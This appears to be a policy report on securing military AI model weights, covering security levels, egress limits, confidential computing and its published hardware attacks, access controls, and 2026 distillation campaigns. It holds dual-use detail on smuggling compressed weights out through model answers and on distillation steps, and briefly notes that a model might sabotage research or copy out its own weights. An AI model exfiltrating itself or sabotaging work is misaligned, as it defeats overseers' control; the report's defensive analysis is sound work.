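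More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government in a letter that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the administration to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they are right, classified networks are at greater risk, because an adversary that couldn't get Mythos could use other models that can do similar work.

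RAND's levels still have meaning, because SL3 is protection from criminals and insiders, however capable they become. But the list of measures may go out of date. RAND said that its feasibility scores described the present and that some might change substantially. It asked for four layers of defence at SL4 partly because leading states have large stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. If a criminal group can now use a model to find them, some of the SL4 measures belong in SL3.

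A model that reads code well speeds up the search for software flaws, but it can't physically steal a drive, and it helps only indirectly with bribing an administrator. Physical barriers and two-person rules should therefore keep more of their value than defences that rely on attackers not finding a bug. Models can also be insider threats. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out, but their draft includes no measures specifically against this.

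Defenders can use the same models, as in the exercise with Mythos, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because a defender has to evaluate a new tool, get approval and install fixes on systems that cannot simply be switched off. Old, custom-built government systems are particularly hard to modernise. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommends dividing networks into sealed-off parts and improving detection now, while planning the longer upgrades. This is sensible for weights too, since a thief who finds one flaw should not be able to reach the file from there.

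### What the protection costs

Much of the burden of the higher security levels falls on research. SL5 bans interactive coding in the weight enclave, so even a one-line change to code that touches the weights must first be tested and signed. Training across several sites may become impossible, because enclaves at different sites cannot connect to each other and any transfer larger than the permitted flow has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could synchronise their training once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative.

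A company that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights has to restrict its staff more. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, count 44 ways to steal the know-how behind a model, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the highest security levels, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Such limits could slow research, since researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, and some would probably leave for an employer that let them talk more freely.

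Suitable sites are also scarce. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them, with companies helping to run them. He would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. Such sites would suit the armed forces better than they would suit the companies, because the military mostly runs models that others have trained. A small secure site for running and fine-tuning models could protect the secret version long before anyone finishes a full-scale facility.

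Slow updates become more dangerous as AI attackers improve. At SL5, RAND puts security firmly ahead of availability, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. That rule keeps out sabotage, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer, and it does more harm than good if attackers can find those flaws in hours. An agency can shorten the delay by paying for an identical system on which to test fixes in advance and a small team ready to install them.

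Companies have little reason to bear these costs alone. Nevo points out that if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A rival that spent less on security could also release its next model sooner. Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later where to use them, so that most of the delay to research comes only when the threat justifies it.

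Security requirements are hardest to meet for small suppliers, such as a start-up that makes models for field devices. Even SL2 calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours and a person works about 40, so filling one post around the clock takes at least five people. That is a sixth of the workforce at a firm of 30, before any work on the 262 controls of SL3, but a very small share of a large developer's staff. The small firm can rent space on an accredited cloud, or hand its weights to the military and keep no copy, though it would then find it harder to fix or improve the model. If the military demanded SL3 of all suppliers at once, it would probably lose some of these small firms and depend more on the few large ones.

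## Can weights be kept from being copied off the machines that run them?

A thief who breaks into the servers running a large model still has to copy out its weights, which are a very large file. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that emails and source code, by contrast, are small enough to be copied out in minutes. If the owner limits how much data can leave the machines holding the weights (an egress limit), even an attacker in full control of those machines might be unable to take the model.

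### The arithmetic of egress limits

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If a thief can send out 1 gigabyte a day without anyone noticing, the theft takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and by then the owner has probably replaced the model. If the thief first compresses the file to one-sixteenth of its size, the theft takes 125 days.

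A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works however the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But the limit has to leave room for the answers users need. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users received that much, the answers would total 15 gigabytes a day, and a thief could try to hide the weights among them.

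*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a thief who smuggles a model's weights out in its answers. The thief already has access to the readable weights of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes), controls 200,000 fake accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of every answer. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the thief can move 600 megabytes a day and needs 6,000 days to copy the whole file. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size cuts this to 188 days. If the owner has a one in a thousand chance of catching the thief on any given day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25% to 83%.

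Theft is much faster if the servers send out images as well as text. One image per account per day would cut the time needed from 6,000 days to about 118, or to less than four if the weights are compressed. Owners can therefore slow theft considerably by running image, voice and video tools on separate machines, so that the servers holding the weights send out only text. These figures are rough because Brown and colleagues assume that sending more data doesn't make a thief easier to catch, which they concede is unrealistic.

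The fake accounts would be hard to get on a military network. Two hundred thousand of them would be more than a tenth of GenAI.mil's users, and each would have to pass the military's identity checks. If the public version of the product uses the same weights, an attacker could try there much more easily.

Owners can also reduce the legitimate traffic. Text compresses well and weights generally don't, so compressing the answers allows a stricter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave the protected network. The hardware cap in their SL5 draft would hold even if an attacker defeated the monitoring software.

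*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, and recommends strong identity checks on the people who send requests. Owners can also rerun some questions on a trusted machine to check that the model would have given those answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) supplies a statistical test for this. An operator can consult the test after every answer and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught attackers who did not know the random numbers the server used to choose its words. After 250 answers, it had not caught some attackers who knew those numbers and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

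At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, far too many to be practical. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long report. Egress limits therefore protect the weights of a model tuned on secret data much better than they protect a short secret passage inside it, or the key to an encrypted copy that the thief already has.

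At least one large developer, Anthropic, has started to use such limits. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary" ones among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. It said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet low enough. To set them up, the company also had to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which it said improved its ability to detect intruders.

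A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from copying weights to a memory stick, and at 1 gigabyte a day, someone could take a 14-gigabyte model in two weeks without compressing it. On a classified network, limits are most needed on removable drives and transfers to other internal machines.

### How small can a thief make the file?

Companies often compress models by a factor of two or four to run them more cheaply. A thief can accept much more damage from compression, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work while compressed. The thief can decompress it after the theft and repair it with some further training.

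Brown and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. The originals use 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. The table shows how the compressed and repaired copies scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score (%) |
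|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues overstate the 1.15-bit result when they call it sixteenfold compression without loss. The compression is fourteenfold, and the model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the damage was probably greater than the exam score suggests. The 7B model did worse, losing five points at only fivefold compression. But it had 50 million tokens of further training to repair the damage, against a billion for the smaller model, so the two results are hard to compare. Even a billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what the original model was trained on, and a state or a large company could easily afford that much training.

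The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression, is also the least certain. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, by that much and found that the reconstructed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they never tested whether the reconstructed model could still answer questions. If it could, and if the same were true of a trillion-weight model, the 2-terabyte file would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes and take under two weeks to copy out. An owner setting a cap should probably plan for sixteenfold compression and leave a wide margin.

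Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by changing the weights. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights so that the weights had fewer patterns that compression could use. The compressed file grew by only 3 to 10%, which would lengthen a 125-day theft by 4 to 13 days.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers. Pieces stolen before and after a change should then not fit together. Researchers found that an attacker could mathematically undo much of the change, and they recovered a usable version of one layer at little cost. Rebuilding a whole model this way looked much harder. The defence costs little to run and might slow a thief down, but an owner shouldn't loosen the egress limit because of it.

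### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

An owner can encrypt the weight file on the disk (at rest), so that someone who steals the disk or a backup cannot use the weights without the key. The owner can also encrypt the file while sending it between sites (in transit). Both methods are well understood and add little overhead, but the server must decrypt the weights before it can answer anyone, because ordinary processors need unencrypted numbers to calculate with. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the system software can then copy the weights from memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

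Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The hardware sets aside a protected area for the model and its software, and encrypts that area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. The area spans the main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, and the two encrypt the data they send each other. The company that runs the machine can switch the area off but should not be able to read its contents.

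The owner of the weights needs to know that the protected area is genuine before it hands over the key to the file. Attestation, the chip's signed proof of what it is running, serves this purpose. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the machine that will run them, and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The machine starts the protected area. Its processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a secret that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces its own signed report.
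3. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU. If someone later alters the software, its fingerprint changes and the key server refuses the next request.

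The weights can leak from the protected area even when every check passes, if the approved software has a bug that lets a user read its memory.

For a commercial assistant on an unclassified network, this arrangement would let the supplier rent a cloud without trusting the cloud's staff, and would also hide the military's questions from them. A classified network can't contact a key server at the supplier's office, so the agency would have to run its own. Whoever administers that server could approve a program that copies the weights out, so two people should have to agree to any change in the list of approved software.

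Researchers disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the older H100 does not, but its successor, the Blackwell B100, does. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that Blackwell, like the H100, keeps weights readable in its memory and relies on access controls to keep others out. The difference matters only against someone who can probe the chip itself, but a military buyer has to consider such attackers and should ask Nvidia to state in writing whether the memory is encrypted.

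### What confidential computing costs

The slowdown from this protection depends heavily on the software. On Nvidia's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1 to 3% after careful tuning and 30 to 40% with untuned software. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures, though they also published the high ones. They did not test whether the protection works.

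In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on the older H100. A 7-billion-weight model produced about 15% less text per second, and users waited 22% longer for the first word. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were about 17% and 28%. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity at first. They ran the tests with one standard protection, Secure Boot, switched off, so a fully secured system might perform differently.

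Encryption barely slows the model's arithmetic. Most of the delay comes from communication, because each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a model may need nearly 200 commands per token. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, the protected system took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one when it sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it recorded them once and replayed them as a batch. An agency should therefore pay for engineers to tune the software before it pays for more chips. At a 15% slowdown, a cluster of 100 GPUs would need about 18 more to do the same work, a serious expense for a department already short of computing capacity.

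The protected area also has to include every machine that handles the weights. Jain and colleagues note that the built-in encryption doesn't cover the ordinary network between racks, and that one unsuitable machine breaks the guarantee for the whole cluster.

### How researchers have broken it

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly defeated these protections. For some of the attacks, the attacker needs only a few minutes with the machine to insert a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out and leave no trace.

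*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and a similar attack, TEE.fail, to a shortcut in the encryption. While the key stays the same, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker can recognise repeats and work back to the secrets. An earlier design for personal computers varied the encryption at each write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the industry gave up that protection to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

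TEE.fail does the most damage to the key-release arrangement. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret an Intel processor uses to sign its reports, which let them forge reports for an unprotected machine. They also passed Nvidia's checks with a genuine report from a different computer. A key server that trusted these reports would send the key to the thief. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update, and both Intel and AMD say they do not promise to stop such physical attacks. In September 2026, other researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack on Intel and AMD processors that uses a board costing less than $200, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026).

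Other attacks need only control of the host's software, which an intruder or a dishonest cloud operator would have. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack on AMD servers that lets the host read and change protected memory and forge the signed report. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, lets the host run its own code inside the protected area. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025. In November, The Hacker News reported two more attacks on AMD processors, Mior and Skyfall, for which server makers were due to get complete fixes in November and December.

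Software flaws like these are a reason to patch quickly and to have the key server refuse any unpatched machine. Defending against the physical attacks requires guards. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly controlled data centres are harder to attack this way, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that key servers accept only individual processors known to be in secure places. An armed force could do this fairly easily because it knows where its data centres are. Confidential computing would then protect mainly against remote intruders and administrators who can't get to the hardware unaccompanied. Industry and government experts who took part in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still ranked confidential computing fourth among the areas where progress would most improve AI security.

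### Scrambling the memory and sealing the hardware

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make a stolen copy of the GPU's memory useless. Normally the software stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across the memory in 2-megabyte pieces, while the model's software keeps a map of where they are. It also fills the spare capacity of the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

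The researchers copied the memory of an unprotected system and rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model within about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Copying 48 gigabytes out of the GPU took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. CloakLM didn't measurably slow the answers of models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Loading took 9 to 36 seconds longer, and rearranging the memory took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, which was negligible if done once every thousand or so steps.

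These are good results for about 300 lines of code, but they show only that CloakLM stops attacks designed for orderly memory. For one of the two attacks, the researchers simulated the spying device in software and tried to recover a small image classifier, not a language model. A thief who adapted to CloakLM might do better, particularly against a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the public weights would give clues to where each piece belongs. CloakLM also depends on the server's own software being secure, so an intruder who takes over the server can read the map. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy.

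Gekker and colleagues' experts put a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth on their list. The module, which is still a proposal, would be sealed hardware that holds the weights and resists attempts to open it. In the ideal version, the weights would go in once and only answers would come out. The main engineering problem is that a model reads a large share of its weights for every token. The processor therefore has to sit inside the sealed unit, along with its power supply and cooling, or have an extremely fast protected link to it. Engineers also couldn't easily repair a unit that destroys its contents when someone opens it.

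### When the enemy holds the machine

Most of these protections assume that the attacker has limited time with the hardware, which isn't true of an enemy who captures a field laptop. The first defence is to encrypt the weights with a key bound to the hardware. The laptop's security chip holds the key and releases it only if the device starts with approved software and the user enters a code. Someone who moves the drive to another computer then can't decrypt the weights. A soldier under stress needs a short code, so the chip should also limit the number of guesses. Every device needs its own key, so that breaking into one doesn't unlock the others.

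If the enemy captures the laptop while it is unlocked, the weights are readable in its memory. The laptop can lock itself after a few idle minutes and clear the key and the weights from memory, but a soldier who has to keep re-entering a code may well find a way to switch the lock off.

Tamper response destroys the key to the encrypted weights when sensors detect that someone has opened the case or interfered with the power. Without the key the encrypted file is useless, and erasing a 32-byte key is much faster than overwriting a 14-gigabyte file. Military radios have long let their operators erase keys. The sensors need a battery to work while the device is off, and a well-equipped laboratory may find a way round them.

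The graphics chip can be a weak point too. *FAARM* (2025) describes how the protected areas on Mali GPUs, which are common in small embedded devices, rely on the chip's internal software without checking it. Earlier researchers had replaced that software with a malicious version that could read protected data and quietly change the model's output. Changed output might be worse than a leak for a unit that recovered a lost device and kept using it. *FAARM* proposes checking the software's signature before the chip runs it. A rugged laptop with a different GPU would not have this flaw, but its buyer should ask how the maker checks the same kind of software.

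Locks can also fail in combat. A hard knock, extreme cold or a dying battery might look like tampering, and a device that needs permission from headquarters to start won't start if the enemy jams the radio. Suppose an army has 1,000 laptops in the field for 90 days, each with a one in a thousand chance per day of locking by mistake. It would have about 90 false locks. If the enemy captured five laptops in that time, the locks would have disabled 18 laptops by mistake for every one captured.

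For an unmodified open-weight model, a lock isn't worth the risk that it will trigger by mistake, and ordinary disk encryption is enough to guard the user's files. If the weights hold sensitive information, the army can reduce the harm from false locks by giving a commander a recovery key, kept away from the device, and by having a lock disable only the model, so that maps and communications keep working.

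It is better to depend less on locking the machine by limiting what a captor could gain from it. A smaller model trained for one task is less useful to a captor than a general one, and it runs on cheaper hardware that the army can replace. The unit can also keep sensitive documents in a separate encrypted library that the model retrieves from. The library would hold only what the current mission requires, and its key would expire when the mission ends. After a false alarm, the unit would lose only some documents, which it could reload at base, and the model would keep working without them.

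## Who may use the model, and can it be copied through its answers?

Encryption and guarded rooms do little against people who are allowed to use the model. Someone with a working account can misuse it or lose the password, and a paying customer can collect enough answers to train an imitation without access to the weights. Access rules help against account misuse but do less against copying, because an imitator uses the model in much the same way as an honest customer.

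### Users, operators and engineers

Users ask the model questions. Operators run the service by creating accounts, installing updates and restarting machines. Engineers work on the weights, for instance by fine-tuning or testing them. Under the principle of least privilege, each person has only the rights their job requires, and only for as long as the job requires them.

| Group | Rights the job requires | Rights to withhold |
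|---|---|---|
| Users | Asking questions, storing their own files | Other people's conversations, any access to the weights |
| Operators | Managing accounts, updates and machines | Readable weights, the content of conversations |
| Engineers | Starting training jobs, seeing test results | Downloading the weights, approving their own requests |

None of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users needs to open a weight file, and few of the people who run the service need to. An operator can restart a server without being able to read the weights on it, if someone else controls the decryption key. Engineers can do most of their work without their own copy of the weights by sending training jobs to the protected machines and getting test scores back.

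A clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to a certain level, such as secret. Need-to-know is a separate test of whether their present work requires a particular piece of information. An analyst who tracks fuel supplies in the Pacific may have a top secret clearance but not need to read about informants in Europe. If engineers fine-tune one model on both subjects, the owner can't apply this test to each passage separately, so everyone with an account should have a need to know everything in the training data. In practice, this means the owner has to either give few people accounts or train the model on a narrow range of subjects.

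RAND's scale requires more than one person's approval for access to the weights from SL3 up. When an engineer requests an action, such as copying the weights to another machine, the system blocks it until a second person checks and approves it. Suppose 100 engineers can copy the weights, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to sell them. The chance that at least one of them would is almost 10%. The chance that at least two would is about 0.5%, and those two would still have to find each other. These figures overstate the benefit, because a thief doesn't need an accomplice if a colleague approves requests without reading them.

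Logs record who asked what, who changed a permission and who accessed the weights. They rarely stop a leak, but they help the owner work out what has leaked. Operators shouldn't be able to edit the logs, because a dishonest one could remove the evidence. The log of users' questions is itself sensitive and needs protection.

In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, notes that Chinese hackers have succeeded by using legitimate users' stolen credentials. In the logs, this looks like fairly ordinary activity by an authorized user. She also worries that a model could help a disgruntled insider. Edward Snowden took years to learn his way around the NSA's systems, and an AI tool trained on network designs might show a novice the loopholes much sooner. This is a reason to limit the information a model is given about the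 network it runs on, as well as who can use it.

Contractors need the same limits, but the owner has less control over them because another company hires and dismisses them. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April got in partly by using one person's permission to evaluate models for an outside firm. An owner can require a named account for each contractor and open it only for a particular job. If a contractor needs access for ten days a year, the account is closed for the other 355, and a stolen password would be useless about 97% of the time.

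### What the rules mean for each deployment

On the unclassified network, stolen accounts are the main concern, so the department should spend first on strong logins and on keeping each user's projects separate. Logging in should require a physical card or security key as well as a password. The supplier's staff should not have permanent access to military conversations.

For the model tuned on secret data, two-person approval matters most when someone wants to move the weights or connect a removable drive. Only a small group of cleared engineers should be able to request either.

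Access rights are harder to divide on the field device because one soldier may be both user and operator, and a second approver may be hours away. The army therefore has to set these rights before the device leaves base. The soldier can ask questions and lock the device but can't export or retrain the model, and a technician at base installs updates. An enemy could also capture the device's log, so it should be short and encrypted, and the unit should clear it after each mission.

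### What strict access costs

Two-person approval delays work when either approver is unavailable. If each of two named approvers is available 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are available only 81% of the time. With a pool of five such approvers, at least two are available more than 99.9% of the time, but the owner has more people to vet and a spy has more people to try to bribe. An emergency override, which lets one officer proceed and immediately alerts a superior, is reasonable for restoring a user's account during an operation, but it is hard to think of an emergency in which someone must copy out the weights alone.

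If a new arrival has to wait three days for an account, a colleague will probably lend them theirs. The newcomer's activity is then logged under the wrong name, and they have access rights that nobody meant to give them. Others may put their questions to a public chatbot on their own phones, where none of the department's controls apply. An agency can avoid much of this by issuing ordinary accounts within minutes and keeping the slow checks for people who work near the model's weights.

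US clearances normally require citizenship, so they exclude many of the foreign engineers that AI companies employ. Foreign-born citizens can qualify, though relatives abroad may lengthen the investigation. Some caution is reasonable, since a hostile government can threaten an engineer's family. But birthplace is a poor guide to loyalty, and a company that relies on it will turn away good engineers and still miss spies born at home. An agency can reduce the loss by letting uncleared engineers improve the base model and try out methods on harmless data, so that only the final fine-tuning needs cleared staff. (Export law has nationality rules of its own.)

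Monitoring makes staff trust their organisation less. Eoyang wants the department and AI companies to develop models that can detect signs of insider risk or psychological manipulation, and asks when a system should alert a user's commander. Such alerts should probably be rare. Suppose 17 of the 1.7 million users are planning serious harm, and the software flags all of them but also flags one in every thousand innocent users. Commanders would get about 1,700 false alarms, or 100 for every real one. Some of the people wrongly flagged would only have asked about stress or a grievance, and their colleagues would learn to avoid asking about such things.

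A small trained team could check the alerts before any commander sees them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that the use of AI in national security complies with the laws on Americans' privacy. Software that reads service members' questions would presumably have to comply with those laws too.

### How an imitator learns from answers

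Distillation requires only the rights of an ordinary user. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes several methods. A typical campaign goes like this:

1. The imitator chooses a skill, such as programming, and prepares thousands of questions that call for it.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), through as many accounts as it needs.
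3. It saves the answers and, where it can get them, the steps of reasoning that led to them.
4. It throws out the poor answers, often with the help of another model.
5. It fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the remaining questions and answers, which makes the student more likely to respond as the teacher did.

The student can also learn from its own attempts, as well as from the teacher's examples. It attempts a problem many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and further training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

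Copying a narrow skill from a model may not take much data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

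Without the teacher's weights, the imitator needs a good model of its own to start from. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines a model that already has its basic abilities. Pre-training still takes a great deal of computing power.

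The student model may also learn the teacher's confident style faster than its judgement. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who has led the accusations against China, said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. However, the copy probably won't refuse the dangerous requests that the original refuses, because answers about coding or mathematics contain few refusals to learn from.

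Restricting the military version of a model does little to protect abilities it shares with a public product. If ChatGPT Mil runs on the same weights as the public ChatGPT, or closely related ones, someone who wants to copy how the military version plans supply routes can ask the public version to plan deliveries. The restriction still protects what the military has added, such as documents and fine-tuning, and any answers the public version refuses to give.

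A copy of the public version could also help an adversary attack the military version, because inputs that mislead a copy sometimes mislead the original too. A military model built separately, with no public version, would avoid this, but its owner would have to pay to develop many abilities that commercial models already have.

### The campaigns that came to light in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

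| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, replies on political subjects that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Over 100 days, it would average about seven questions a day, fewer than many honest programmers ask.

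Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. Outsiders can't verify much of this. Defense One (2026) reports that, in the same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distil its models.

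The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum to federal agencies. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract the abilities of American models, according to ASIS International. He named no companies. The Next Web described the memorandum as a policy statement without sanctions. Agencies were to share intelligence with developers, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

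On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models. MiniMax reportedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product.

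The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. An embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development of AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The dates also weaken the case against DeepSeek. The agencies connect its campaign with V3 and R1, which DeepSeek first released in December 2024 and January 2025. But most of the American models on SecureWorld's list, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after that. These newer models could have helped to train later versions of V3 and R1, but not the original ones.

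### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Nobody in this argument is neutral, including Anthropic, which supports restrictions on selling chips to China and argues that rapid Chinese progress is weaker evidence against those restrictions if much of it came from copying.

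The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, well under 1% of a pre-training collection of tens of trillions. But a good worked example is worth far more in post-training than the same amount of ordinary web text, which is why people assemble sets as small as 10,750 examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small for a company supposedly built on copying, though it may have taken more from other developers, or through accounts that Anthropic missed.

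The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That is a fair objection to using the figure as the full cost of the model, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no independent estimate of that cost.

A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows when distillation gets harder. Anthropic tightened its defences in the autumn of 2026, but on 19 November a US rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in some overseas data centres. VOA reports that Z.AI's next flagship model is already behind schedule and that the rule could delay it further. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. For now, the evidence best supports the view that distillation saves rivals time and money on particular skills,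 and that without it they would probably still make progress, but more slowly.

Even a partial copy of a model could have military value. Just Security argues that the government's strongest reason to act is to keep extracted abilities from reaching China's military and intelligence services. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to supply those services with civilian technology.

### Proposed penalties

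Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing systems, but the boundary between prohibited distillation and standard industry practice is blurred, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese officials made a similar point when American officials raised the matter in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

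On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation became theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

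Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. Two later proposals target buyers. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would exclude a list of Chinese developers' models from the Department of Defense, along with any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Neither proposal had become law by October.

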